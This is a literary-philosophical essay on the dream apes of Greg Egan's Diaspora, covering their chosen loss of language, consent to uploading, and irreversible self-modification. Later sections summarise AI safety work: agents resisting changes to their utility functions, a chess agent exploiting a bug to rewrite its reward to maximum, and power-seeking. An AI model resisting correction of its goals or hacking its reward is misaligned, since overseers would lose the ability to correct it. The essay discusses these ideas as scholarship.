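# The dream apes of Greg Egan's Diaspora: giving up intelligence on purpose

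## Who the dream apes are in Greg Egan's Diaspora

The dream apes are a people in *Diaspora*, a 1997 science fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. They descend from humans who changed their own genes to reduce their capacity for language to about the level of a chimpanzee. The descendants cannot undo the change, and they probably do not know that anyone made it. Egan gives them little space in the early chapters, with only a few lines of dialogue in chapter 3 and a passage in chapter 5. Most of what a reader learns about them there comes from one speech by one character.

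### The world of 2975

In *Piffle interview* (Farr, 1997), Egan described the setting of *Diaspora* as a future about a thousand years off in which most of human civilisation has moved inside computers. The people who live there as software are called polis citizens, and their communities are polises. A smaller population of software minds, the gleisners, run in humanoid robots and live mostly in space. Everyone who still has a biological body is a flesher. The migration from flesh to software began in the late twenty-first century and is called the Introdus. The word also refers to the nanomachines that upload a mind by scanning the body, which destroys it.

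Fleshers differ from one another far more than people do now. Yee's (2000) review of *Diaspora* divides them into statics, who have tried to stay close to the ancestral human form, and exuberants, who have used biotechnology to change themselves, sometimes drastically. The dream apes count as exuberants.

The story opens on 15 May 2975 in Konishi polis, whose hardware lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra. In *Orphanogenesis* (1997), the first chapter, Egan describes how a piece of non-sentient software grows a new citizen, Yatima, who has no parents. The software picks a thousand untested fields in the code for Yatima's mind and sets them at random, to find out what they do. Yatima is therefore an experiment in mind design before ve ever hears about anyone else's. ("Ve", with "ver" for him or her and "vis" for his or her, is the neutral pronoun that Egan borrowed from the novelist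 Keri Hulme for most of his characters.)

In chapter 3 Yatima and a friend, Inoshiro, borrow two abandoned gleisner bodies and visit a colony of fleshers near the ruins of Atlanta. A couple, Liana Zabini and Orlando Venetti, receive them. Both are bridgers, exuberants who vary their children's minds by small steps. Egan told O'Keeffe (1998), in *noise! interview*, that he wanted being software to seem perfectly ordinary and having a body to seem "very strange and limiting". The visitors bring that outlook to Atlanta, but a flesher describes the dream apes.

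### Liana's account

Rupert Cocke reprints much of Liana's speech in *culture war bridgers*, an essay on present-day politics. Liana leads up to the dream apes by explaining that fleshers have made thousands of artificial changes to their genes since the Introdus. Some changes only adapted the body to a new diet or habitat. Living in a new habitat often required new instincts too, since nobody thrives in the ocean without the right reflexes, so people began to alter their brains. Some then also altered language, perception and thought.

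One of the visitors asks whether the dream apes are an example. Liana answers that they stand "at one extreme", and makes five claims about them:

- Their ancestors stripped back the language centres to the level of the higher primates.
- They still have a stronger general intelligence than any other primate. (She must mean the non-human ones, since statics are primates too.)
- Their material culture has shrunk dramatically.
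- They "can no longer modify themselves, even if they want to".
- They probably do not understand their own origins any more.

She states the first four flatly but hedges the last with "I doubt". That seems right, since she could not easily ask the people she is describing.

Liana does not explain how the claims are connected, but the connection is easy to infer. Editing a genome takes instruments and a large body of knowledge that each generation has to teach to the next, and a people with an ape's capacity for language cannot teach it. So when the founders removed language, they also removed the means of restoring it, whether or not they had thought about that. On this reconstruction, nothing in a dream ape's biology rules out the reverse change, but no dream ape could carry it out.

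Liana then calls the dream apes an exception, "a deliberate renunciation of possibilities", and turns to exuberants whose changes she finds "more constructive". Some added neural structures for handling new categories, so they can think about abstract ideas in genetics, meteorology, biochemistry or ecology as easily as a static thinks about a rock or an animal. Others altered the structures they had inherited, with no goal beyond seeing how their thinking would change. They did to themselves roughly what the Konishi software did to Yatima.

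Through all this exploring, some exuberants have changed so much that they can barely understand one another, even with software to interpret. "We're losing each other," Liana tells the visitors. She thinks these groups divide the world into different categories and care about wildly different things, unlike peoples of the past, who had the same kind of brain but used different words.

The bridgers' founders came to Atlanta from Turin three centuries earlier with a plan for this. Bridgers also change their children's minds, but they make small changes in different directions, so that each generation is more varied than the last and there are no gaps in the range. Suppose, for illustration, that some mental trait runs from 0 to 100, and two people can talk comfortably if they are within 20 points of each other. Two exuberant peoples who have jumped to opposite ends have no common ground. If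 the bridgers keep somebody at every point, a person at 0 can talk to one at 20, who talks to one at 40, and so on up to 100. That chain has four people in between, which is also the most that Liana says any two bridgers currently need.

Every link in such a chain is a conversation. Liana never claims that a chain could reach the dream apes, and it is hard to see how one would. The bridgers could presumably raise people with less and less language, but the last of them would still have to converse with someone who has almost none. Liana may set the dream apes apart because they have given up talking, whereas the other exuberants have only grown too different to understand each other. This is also a reason to take her verdict with some care. She belongs to a community that exists to keep minds in touch, and the founders' choice looks like "renunciation" from there. She does not report what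 the founders would have called it.

### What they lost and what they kept

Short descriptions of the dream apes tend to make the loss sound bigger or vaguer than Liana does. Wikipedia's *Diaspora* (2010) says the ancestors bred out "the capacity for speech and some of the higher brain-functions". This is not exactly false, because language is a higher brain function, but it suggests a general dulling that Liana does not describe. *Diaspora* on TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of story devices, goes further. It lists the dream apes under "Formerly Sapient Species" and says the ancestors removed "most of their sapience". A second entry on the same page mentions only language and is much closer to the novel. The publisher's blurb on Apple Books says some fleshers "devolved into dream apes", as if the change had simply happened to them.

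According to Liana, the founders removed language and, with it, everything that depends on language. She does not detail how much that includes, but the first chapter gives a fairly exact idea of where Egan places language in a mind, because he narrates a mind's growth step by step.

The developing mind of the orphan Yatima first learns to recognise recurring images and words. The parts that recognise them then link up, so that the sight of a lion primes the mind for the word "lion" and for the things lions do, such as chasing antelope. Egan writes that the orphan has now begun to hold expectations. The mind next forms what he calls symbols, which carry a web of implications and can be triggered by other symbols even when no lion is in view. Once formed, the symbols compete for control of the networks that produce language. The winning symbols produce a short sentence about a lion chasing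 an antelope, and the orphan begins "to hear itself think".

In this picture, a mind can recognize and expect things without sentences. Sentences add a running narration, which picks out one or two of the many threads of thought and holds on to them. Yatima is software, so the comparison with a flesher is loose, though the first Konishi minds were translations of human DNA. If a flesher's brain works in a similar way, a dream ape could recognize a lion, expect the hunt and perhaps plan around it, but ve would lack most of the means to put any of this into words, for verself or for a neighbour. Egan does not draw this inference from chapter 1 to chapter 3, but it fits Liana's claim that the dream apes' general intelligence stayed above that of other apes.

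### Why the founders did it

The best-known explanation is that they wanted to be innocent and close to nature. Wikipedia gives their motive as "apparently in order to attain a primal innocence and rapport with nature", though a March 2010 copy of the article already had a "citation needed" tag on the word "apparently". Cocke also describes the dream apes as former humans who wanted to be at one with nature, but in his own linking sentence, outside the quotation from Liana. TV Tropes gives a different motive, "a wholesale renunciation of modern society". This looks like an altered version of Liana's phrase, since in the novel the founders renounced possibilities.

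Liana gives no motive in chapter 3, and there is none in the chapter 5 passage about a dream ape child in the jungle. Only chapters 3 to 5 and most of chapter 6 were checked for this report, so a reason could still appear in the later chapters or the glossary. Egan discusses *Diaspora* in several of the five interviews from 1997 to 2009 collected on his website, but he doesn't mention the dream apes in any of them.

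Liana does establish that the change was deliberate. People with full command of language and biotechnology chose to have descendants with neither. It is unclear how much of the result they intended. They may have wanted to be rid of language and given little thought to whether anyone could reverse the decision. Or they may have wanted the change to be permanent, so that their descendants could never start on the exuberants' experiments again.

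The nature story is a reasonable guess, since both the jungle and the name suggest it, but other guesses fit the same few lines about as well. The founders might have blamed language for war, or for the habit of dwelling on death. Readers have to supply a reason before they can judge whether the founders chose wisely, and their verdict will depend on which reason they supply.

### Egan's threshold

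Egan also shed light on how he sees such a change in a 2008 interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford, which the Australian magazine *Aurealis* published in August 2009. Blackford (2009), *Aurealis interview*, discusses Freud's idea that science has dealt humans a series of humiliations: Copernicus moved them from the centre of the universe, Darwin made them animals, and Freud showed that they do not control their own minds. Egan agrees that the mind arises from natural processes like everything else. But he argues that the demotions stop somewhere, because humans have "already crossed a threshold" that puts them on an equal footing, in a certain sense, with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

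He draws an analogy with Turing completeness, from computer science. Any computer that can perform a certain basic set of operations can run any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Egan gives the example of his 1988 Amiga 500, which could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that "something broadly similar" holds for minds. Aliens with a billion years' head start might think faster and know far more, but a human with enough patience "and a very large notebook" could understand whatever they had to say.

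Blackford posted this passage on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), and several of his readers objected. One, signing as wsinda, argued that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they ought to be able to understand us. That misses Egan's claim, which is about a set of general-purpose mental tools, not the material they run on. Harald Striepe made the better objection that understanding something complex may require holding many parts of it in mind at once, so a person with too little working memory would not come to understand it by turning pages. Athena Andreadis granted the formal argument but thought that minds in different bodies and surroundings might still reach fundamentally different conclusions. Her objection is close to what Liana tells the visitors about the exuberants.

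If Egan is right, the exuberants who think easily about weather or genes think differently from other people but not at a higher level, and a static with enough patience could in principle follow their thinking. The bridgers' chain is a way of organising that patient effort. The dream apes seem to be the only people in Liana's account who became less intelligent. In the terms of the interview, they might be said to have crossed back below the threshold.

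That is an interpretation Egan does not offer himself. In the interview, more than ten years after the novel came out, he named abstract reasoning as the thing to master and did not mention language. Liana never says that the dream apes cannot reason abstractly. Whether they are below the line depends on how far abstract reasoning can go without words, and neither the interview nor her speech settles that.

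The notebook is the strongest argument for the reading. Egan's human keeps up with the aliens by taking notes and returning to them, but a dream ape cannot write. Even if a clever one could work out an abstract idea alone, ve could not store it or pass it on, so the next would have to start from nothing.

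## The dream ape child and rescue without consent

The dream apes' lack of language becomes a matter of life and death in chapter 5, "Burster", set in 2996, twenty-one years after the first visit to Atlanta. As Egan explains in a summary on his website, a lunar observatory has detected gravitational waves from Lac G-1, a nearby pair of neutron stars that are about to collide and send a flash of gamma rays over the Earth. Nobody had expected the collision for another seven million years. Yatima and Inoshiro go back in robot bodies to warn the fleshers, carrying Introdus nanomachines that can upload anyone who wants to leave.

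Less than a day before the burst, Inoshiro and Yatima meet a dream ape child in the jungle. Inoshiro wants to upload the child at once. Ve argues that nobody will ever be able to explain the choice to the child, so there is no point in waiting for an answer, and that the child need not lose everything, because friends and a forest could be copied as well. Yatima answers, "We don't have the right to do it by force." They struggle, and the child runs away.

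Inoshiro's proposal is more drastic than pulling a child out of a river, because ve would be destroying a healthy child's body on the basis of a forecast. If the promised company is to be the child's actual friends, somebody also has to catch and scan each of them, and they can't consent either. The burst threatens them all, so this may be a reason to upload the whole band, but that is a much bigger undertaking than the one Inoshiro starts on.

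### The meeting and the burst

The dream apes have no representative at the planetary meeting where Yatima and Inoshiro deliver their warning, and Yatima thinks of them as beyond reach. They probably couldn't have sent anyone, since a delegate has to follow the speeches and report back. A static diplomat at the meeting stirs up suspicion that the visitors have come to trick or force everyone into the polises, and many fleshers reject the warning or act on it too late.

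This makes Yatima's refusal in the jungle look better. If Inoshiro had uploaded the child, the diplomat's accusation would have been true in at least one case, and the visitors could have lost what little trust they had if the news got out. But Yatima's stated reason is about rights, and would apply even if nobody found out.

The burst then destroys the atmosphere, and Liana dies. Yatima finds Orlando dying and uploads him without his consent, which ve regards as a violation of his autonomy, then does the same to other dying bridgers. The Kirkus Reviews review mistakenly describes Orlando as the only one saved. Chapter 6 reports the end of flesher life on Earth, and SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* likewise describes a disaster that destroys the part of humanity still living in the flesh. The dream apes were fleshers, so this implies that they are extinct.

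### Whether running away is a refusal

The child has seen only two machines fighting over ver, and running from that is sensible whatever the machines intend. By fleeing, the child has refused to be grabbed, but ve cannot have refused life in a polis, because ve has no idea that polises exist.

Respecting a refusal normally means letting a person's judgement about their own life stand, even when it is a bad one. The child has made no judgement about uploading. Doctors face the same problem with infants and unconscious patients, and they decide whether to treat them by asking what the patient would have wanted or, failing that, what would be good for the patient.

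The first of those tests fails for a dream ape. To work out what the child would say if ve understood the offer, we have to imagine ver with a language and some notion of computers and neutron stars, and a child with those would not be a dream ape. That leaves the test of the child's good, which favours Inoshiro because the alternative is probably death.

Yatima could fall back on the word "force". The scheme of rights in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, helps to show how well that would work. The main reply to Feinberg used here comes from the philosopher Joseph Millum. Neither of them discusses *Diaspora*, which came out seventeen years after Feinberg's essay, so this section applies their arguments to a case they did not consider.

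*The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) describes a scheme that sorts rights into three groups. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be physically assaulted. Other rights, such as the right to practise a religion, belong only to autonomous adults. The third group belongs mainly to children and includes dependency rights, which are claims to things that a child needs and has to get from adults. *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, which applies the scheme to medicine, gives food, shelter and protection as examples.

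Yatima's objection fits the first group. The child has a right not to have vis body destroyed, whether or not ve can say so. But Millum allows an exception to the wrong of amputating an infant's legs where "some pressing medical condition required it", and a lethal burst of radiation is surely as pressing as gangrene. The child's claim to protection also counts against Yatima's objection, because no dream ape can shield ver from the radiation and the two visitors can save ver.

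They also can't put the decision off. *Is selecting better than modifying?*, a paper on gene editing, cites Feinberg's view that irreversible decisions should wait until the child is mature enough to make them. A dream ape will never be mature enough, and by the next day doing nothing will be irreversible too.

Inoshiro therefore has the better case if the forecast is right. The fleshers had some reason to doubt it, since astronomers had been wrong by seven million years. If the stars had not collided, Inoshiro would have destroyed a child's body for nothing. But Yatima also believes the forecast, and does not give doubt about it as a reason to object.

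### What the founders could decide for their descendants

The dream apes' founders chose a life without machines, and presumably without visitors offering nanomachines, but the child never made that choice. This weakens another argument for leaving the dream apes alone, which is that doing so respects their founders.

Feinberg's essay had a real dispute of this sort as its background, according to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, another paper that applies his idea. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court exempted Old Order Amish children from Wisconsin's school attendance law. The Amish had argued that secular education might eventually end their culture. Feinberg thought they were severely limiting what their children could go on to do.

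He argued that children hold certain adult rights "in trust". A child cannot exercise them yet, but other people can violate them in advance by removing the options before the child grows up. In his example, a two-month-old infant already has the right to walk down the pavement, and anyone who cut off the infant's legs would violate that right before the infant could use it. He calls the whole set of these rights the right to an open future.

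The dream apes' founders seem to have committed a clear case of the same wrong. An Amish adult who left school early can still take up studying at thirty, but a dream ape cannot decide to learn to talk. A standard reply to open-future arguments about genes does not help the founders. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* argues that a genetic change closes off a child's future only if genes settle a great deal about how a life goes. That objection is often fair, but the founders in the novel cut back the language centres, and no upbringing can make up for that.

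Millum thinks that Feinberg's argument fails, and he takes it apart step by step:

1. Autonomy rights protect certain choices, so nobody else may make those choices for the holder without a very strong justification.
2. Children who grow into autonomous adults will have these rights.
3. It will therefore be wrong, at that time, to make the protected choices for them.
4. It is therefore wrong to make those choices for them now.

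The fourth step does not follow from the third. Millum argues that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now. If Amitabh tells Bailu today that she can borrow his pen, she has permission, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child has no autonomy yet, so there is none to respect.

He also thinks the example of the legs is misleading. Cutting them off is an assault, and would be wrong even if the infant were never going to walk. The infant also loses a capacity, whereas people who cite Feinberg are usually arguing about options, which parents close off all the time. Millum imagines a father who declines to have his baby baptised into a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. His daughter can never join, but it is hard to believe that he has wronged her. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) argues that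 there is no such distinct right, and that the sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

These objections seriously weaken Feinberg's case against the Amish, but they do much less to defend the founders, who took away a capacity. Millum does not dispute that children have a claim to develop the capacities they need to make their own decisions. He says that parents who brainwashed a child until she was "literally unable to think for herself" would wrong her by stunting those capacities. Dream apes may well think for themselves to some extent, given how much general intelligence Liana credits them with, but a permanent loss of language is much closer to the brainwashing than to the missed baptism.

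It is less clear whom the founders wronged. If they edited their own embryos, the first children lost something, because they would otherwise have grown up speaking. But the child in the jungle has dream ape parents and probably many generations of dream ape ancestors. Ve was never going to become a speaking adult, so on Feinberg's account there is nothing to hold in trust for ver. Without the founders' change, ve would almost certainly not have existed, and it is hard to say that an act harmed someone who owes their existence to it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, reports "considerable dispute" over how genetic interventions could threaten the right at all. Perversely, because the founders removed the capacity so thoroughly, their later descendants have no claim to it under Feinberg's argument.

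Even so, the founders gain no authority over the child. Unlike someone who turns down a rescue for themselves, they were deciding about other people's lives. Feinberg and Millum both hold that living parents have only limited authority to do that for their children, and it would be strange if ancestors whom the dream apes have probably forgotten had more.

It is unclear what obeying the founders would involve, because Liana does not give their reasons and they had no cause to plan for a gamma-ray burst. They might not have objected to a copied forest inside a polis if they only wanted to be rid of words, but the idea would have appalled them if they wanted their descendants to live and die as other animals do.

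Uploading might even undo what they did. Once the child was in a polis, somebody could presumably give ver the capacity for language, and ve could then decide about vis own future. But that would alter the child's mind without vis consent, and any later approval would come from the altered mind. Inoshiro, who promises friends and a forest, seems to intend something more modest.

### Yatima and Orlando

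Yatima refuses to upload the child by force but then overrides Orlando, even though only Orlando could have understood the offer. If forced uploading is wrong because it violates autonomy, the objection is stronger in Orlando's case. He was a competent adult who had stayed in the flesh all his life, in a world where people could move to the polises. That was some evidence of what he wanted, though it doesn't show that he would rather have died than be uploaded, just as choosing to live in a city doesn't mean choosing to die there. Yatima had no comparable evidence about the child.

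Ve could point to two differences. Orlando was already dying, so Yatima did not have to predict what would happen to him otherwise, and he had hardly any bodily life left to lose. Once uploaded, he could also tell Yatima whether he was grateful or would rather have been left to die, which the child could not have done. Orlando later joins the interstellar expedition that gives the novel its title, and has a son. This suggests that the upload was good for him, but it is weaker evidence that Yatima had the right to do it, because people can go on to live well after something that should not have been done to them.

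These differences might justify what Yatima did, but the principle ve stated in the jungle made no exception for the dying. Ve does not claim one either, since ve counts the upload as a violation. Perhaps ve objected only to overpowering someone who resists, and a dying man barely resists. But a rule with that limit would not protect people too weak to struggle, who need it most.

Once Yatima has uploaded several bridgers without consent, this looks more like a policy than a lapse under terrible pressure. The most likely policy is that autonomy matters a great deal but imminent death can outweigh it. That view is reasonable, and very close to what Inoshiro argued a day earlier about a child who had less autonomy to violate and, as far as both of them knew, about a day to live.

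In the years after the burst, Yatima and others keep trying to save the surviving fleshers from starvation, poisoning and suffocation by offering to upload them. This doesn't help any dream apes still alive.

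## Inoshiro's sealed beliefs, value drift and choices that cannot be undone

Inoshiro, who was ready to upload the dream ape child without asking, later makes an irreversible choice about verself. In chapter 6, "Divergence", Yatima finds that Inoshiro has dealt with vis grief for the fleshers by running an old outlook, software that polis citizens use to change their own moods, values or beliefs. This one makes its user believe that striving is futile and reject every mode of reasoning that could expose the outlook's faults. Inoshiro has stopped caring about the physical world. Yatima wants to move to Carter-Zimmerman, a polis whose citizens study the physical universe, and tries to persuade Inoshiro to come too, but fails.

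Outlooks don't have to work this way. Later in the novel, citizens called the Star Puppies stay awake for a whole interstellar flight and run outlooks to keep themselves joyful and sane. Another citizen, Hermann, has reinvented vis personality so many times that ve calls verself vis own great-great-grandchild. Hermann may well have changed more than Inoshiro, but each version of Hermann was able to create the next.

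Inoshiro could presumably stop the outlook as easily as ve started it, if ve wanted to. But ve would need a reason to want to, such as evidence that striving sometimes works, and ve now dismisses such reasons before they can influence ver. A dream ape, by contrast, might be able to want a change, without words, but has no means of making it.

Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a reader's wiki, records that Inoshiro adopts Buddhism and permanently loses the will to strive. "Buddhism" is that reader's label and is slightly misleading, because people often argue about Buddhism and some Buddhists leave the religion.

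Yatima thinks the result is no longer Inoshiro. If Yatima is right, vis friend has in effect died and been replaced by a stranger. If Yatima is wrong, Inoshiro is still there and holds some beliefs that Yatima finds terrible. Either way, the principle Yatima stated in the jungle would forbid removing the outlook by force, because even the stranger would have a claim to be left alone.

Inoshiro's choice is easier to defend than that of the dream apes' founders, because ve chose only for verself, while they chose for descendants who had no say. But Inoshiro may end up in a worse state. Dream apes can still learn that a berry is poisonous, and can change their minds about anything they are able to think about. Inoshiro has kept vis intelligence but cannot use it to question the belief ve now lives by.

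### Why an agent would usually refuse

According to a standard argument, a rational agent would not do what Inoshiro did. The argument comes from *The basic AI drives*, in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), writing about machines, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is a rule that scores every outcome by how much an agent wants it.

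Suppose an agent has a utility function U and can choose among several modifications to itself, including none. For each modification m, it calculates E[U | m], the average value of U over the possible outcomes, and picks the modification with the highest average. If a modification would replace U with another function V, the agent still judges it by U, even though the modified agent might be delighted with its life. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose owner wants it to play checkers (draughts) as well. The robot would resist this change because it would then play less chess, but it would accept a better chess algorithm.

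Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees what a modification will do and scores the future by its current utility function. They describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. An agent that scored the future by its future utility function would count this as a success.

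The argument's prediction for Inoshiro depends on what ve wanted. If ve wanted the fleshers to be alive, or the universe to be less dangerous, the outlook did nothing for either goal and ve should have refused it. If ve mainly wanted to stop hurting, the outlook fully achieved that goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) draws the same distinction for machines. A robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can simply increase the count, while one whose goal is to actually win has to play. Grieving people usually want both kinds of thing, and a single fixed utility function is a poor model of them.

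The founders are an easier case, because the argument does not count against them if they valued a simple life more than understanding. By their own standards, a future without language would have been better than one with it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* allows for an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for the argument to hold, one of which is that the agent's goals do not endorse the modification. The founders' goals may have endorsed giving up language.

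Omohundro's agents guard their values because a future self with the same values is the best available means of getting what they want now. If the founders wanted their descendants to live simply, they could make any other life impossible instead of passing on a love of simplicity and hoping it lasted. They had to act only once, so this is probably more reliable than teaching, which requires the Amish to persuade each new generation.

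Omohundro also lists circumstances in which an agent would let its goals change. Most are too odd to matter here, such as a utility function that rewards its own deletion, but he thinks a defeated military system would accept changes that keep some of its original goals rather than be destroyed. If the founders believed that talking, tool-making humans were going to wipe themselves out, they might similarly have given up part of what they cared about to save the rest. But nothing in Liana's account supports that motive over any other.

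### Losing an ability and changing a value

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-modification. In the first, the agent changes its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, but keeps its utility function. In the second, it changes the utility function, and its actions change as a result. The dream apes look more like the first kind. Their ancestors removed an ability, and a dream ape may still want what most animals and people want, such as food, company and safety. Inoshiro is closer to the second, since ve can presumably still do mathematics but no longer sees the point of doing much of it.

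Both cases combine a change in values with a loss of ability. Someone without language probably cannot value justice between nations or the proof of a theorem, so the dream apes' founders removed some values along with language. Inoshiro's values changed, but ve also lost the use of certain kinds of reasoning.

It is also hard to tell the two apart from outside. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least where an agent cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives the maximum value whenever the latest action follows the policy. So an observer who sees that dream apes never build boats can't conclude from this alone that they are unable to, because creatures that could build boats but didn't care to would behave the same way. Liana's account settles the matter for the dream apes only because it includes their history.

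The distinction matters for value drift, which is change over time in what a person or lineage values, especially change that the earlier self would reject. An agent that keeps its values but knows less than it should will make mistakes it can still recognise, while one that chooses badly among modifications may damage the part of itself that makes the next choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models both. In its model, imperfect knowledge did not lead to misaligned goals later, but imperfect optimisation, where the agent doesn't always choose the best action, could make its alignment deteriorate exponentially through repeated self-modification.

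The dream apes cannot enter this spiral because they cannot modify themselves at all. Their values can still drift through habit and natural selection, and none of them can remember what the founders hoped for. Inoshiro has the opposite problem, since vis values will probably stay exactly as ve set them on a day when ve was in no condition to choose well.

### What it is worth to be able to go back

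A made-up example shows how much depends on whether a choice can be reversed. Suppose one of the founders gives their current life a score of 6, and thinks life without language is equally likely to be wonderful, scoring 10, or dreadful, scoring 0. The average is (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, which is less than 6, so it is better to keep language.

Now suppose that a bad result can be undone, which brings the family back to 6. With the same odds and scores as before, the average becomes (10 + 6) / 2 = 8, so the founder should try the experiment. The founder should even give something up to keep the change reversible, perhaps by paying for a laboratory and people to run it. If that lowers the average by less than 2 points, the experiment is still better than staying at 6.

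*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports formal work by Dmitri Gallow which found that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping their options open. The paper adds that valuing options is very different from valuing them above everything else. In the example, a founder who would have to give up 4 points for the laboratory should stay at home. A founder who was certain that the new life would score 10 would have no use for a laboratory, however few points it required.

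The average is 8 only if somebody is certain to notice the bad result and reverse it. If the chance of that is p, the average is 5 + 3p, which is better than staying only if p is more than one third. Somebody might also reverse a good result by mistake, turning a 10 into a 6. If the chance of that is q, the full average is 5 + 3p − 2q. A guardian who reverses every case gives p = q = 1 and an average of 6, the same as staying, so the way back is only worth having if whoever controls it can tell a good result from a bad one.

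For the dream apes, p is close to zero if they have to rely on themselves. Other exuberants could presumably have restored their language, but they would have had to judge from outside whether a wordless life was going well. People who live by talking might easily decide that it was not, even if it was. The scores are also a problem because they are the founder's, and a dream ape might be quite content with a life the founder would have scored at 0.

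Asking Inoshiro would not help either, since ve would report that all was well in both cases. Before running the outlook, ve could perhaps have arranged for it to stop after a year, so that ve could decide again without its influence. The founders could have let a few families go first while the rest kept their language and watched. Both plans leave the decision with someone who is still able to make it, though neither is painless. A contented Inoshiro might object strongly as the year ran out, and somebody would have to decide whether the earlier self had the right to overrule the later one.

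### More intelligence or less

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed their biological limits, mostly argue about gaining abilities rather than giving them up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for enhancement by comparing humans with the great apes. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies and complicated societies. He thinks humans may be just as badly placed to understand a greatly enhanced successor, and so may be missing extremely valuable ways of living.

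This conflicts less than it seems to with Egan's view that a human with enough patience and a large notebook could follow anything. Bostrom has practical limits in mind, like the inability to picture a 200-dimensional sphere or to read and remember every book in the Library of Congress. He does not say that the successors would have ideas no finite sentence could express.

A dream ape cannot miss philosophy, so a happy dream ape is weak evidence that the founders chose well, just as a happy human is weak evidence that nothing better is possible. Bostrom also borrows a test from the philosopher David Lewis, under which something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. The founders could have used this test to argue that anyone who really knew the wordless life would want it, but nobody can live that life and think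 clearly about its merits at the same time. Someone who had tried it and come back could judge it from memory, which is another reason to want a way back.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord respond to people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences. They ask such people whether lowering it would be good. Most will say no. Those who say no must then believe that intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small step either way makes things worse. Few possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were at one. Unless the opponents can explain the coincidence, Bostrom and Ord suspect them of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

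The test is a good one, but it doesn't work against the dream apes' founders. Only someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence has to justify that position, and the founders thought that less would be better. Bostrom and Ord do say that practically everyone would call it "the height of foolishness" to lower one's own intelligence, for instance by eating lead paint, but this appeals to a general agreement that the founders don't share. Eating lead paint also brings no benefit, while the founders presumably expected to gain something they cared about. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and reducing a human's capacity for language to an ape's is a very large change.

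People often object that raising intelligence is risky because nobody can foresee the consequences. Bostrom and Ord reply with a story about a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, who debate whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, let alone literature or humour, so the unknown consequences included enormous benefits. Greater intelligence can also lower risk by helping people foresee natural disasters and protect themselves.

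A later critic of the test found the tribe example unpersuasive. The critic grants that the cleverer *Australopithecus* would probably live longer, but sees no good reason to think it would be happier, since people in pre-industrial groups seem at least as happy as people in industrial societies. This helps the founders' case if they wanted happiness. It only partly answers Bostrom and Ord, who also value understanding and art for their own sake. The point about disasters also applies to the novel, because the dream apes could not understand a warning about the burst, although many fleshers who did understand it died too.

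Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. In it, poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, so people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to clear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before the poisoning. Few people would add fresh poison to prevent this, so few should object to the same gain without the poison.

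A variant makes the founders' side somewhat harder to defend. In it, a harmless virus is about to give the dream apes' next generation the capacity for speech, and a visitor could stop it. Most people would feel that the visitor should leave the virus alone, even if they think the founders were within their rights. We don't know whether a dream ape would feel the same.

### Small steps, drift and lock-in

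Inoshiro changed all at once. In the essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala worries that people could reach much the same state gradually. Once people can edit their desires, somebody having a bad day might adjust their brain to feel "just a little better, all the time". Permanent bliss then seems less repellent than it did, so they adjust it a little more. Each change appeals to the person making it, and the last one leaves them perfectly satisfied and doing nothing.

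Omohundro's ideal agent would avoid this kind of slide. It would see that the first adjustment made the second more likely, and so on to the end, and would judge the whole sequence by its original values. Real people tend instead to judge each step by whatever they value at the time, and they never choose the final state over the original one.

Sotala also worries about competition. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and kept moving the copies to fresh dishes. After 74 generations a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220, because strands that dropped the unneeded parts copied themselves faster. Sotala thinks minds could likewise lose faculties that technology makes unnecessary. In one scenario he takes from Bostrom, people hire outside software to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, until they have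 cut away so much of their brains that no conscious experience is left. They also give up language, but for convenience rather than out of a wish for a simpler life.

One commenter replied that people would not devolve by accident, and probably not on purpose. The commenter added that even if some parents did this to their children, the children could choose gene therapy later. That is a sensible answer for most changes, but it fails when the change removes the ability to understand or ask for the therapy, as it does for the fictional dream apes.

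A recent LessWrong post discusses what would happen to human values if superintelligent AI did what people want and could also help them change what they want. Its author compares this to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane fixed to its own bonnet. Most people might endorse every change after careful thought, and society could still lose everything its ancestors cared about. The author puts the chance of this at roughly 50 per cent. The author also rejects the obvious remedy of lock-in, which means fixing today's values for good, because they are partly products of their time and would fit a changing world worse and worse.

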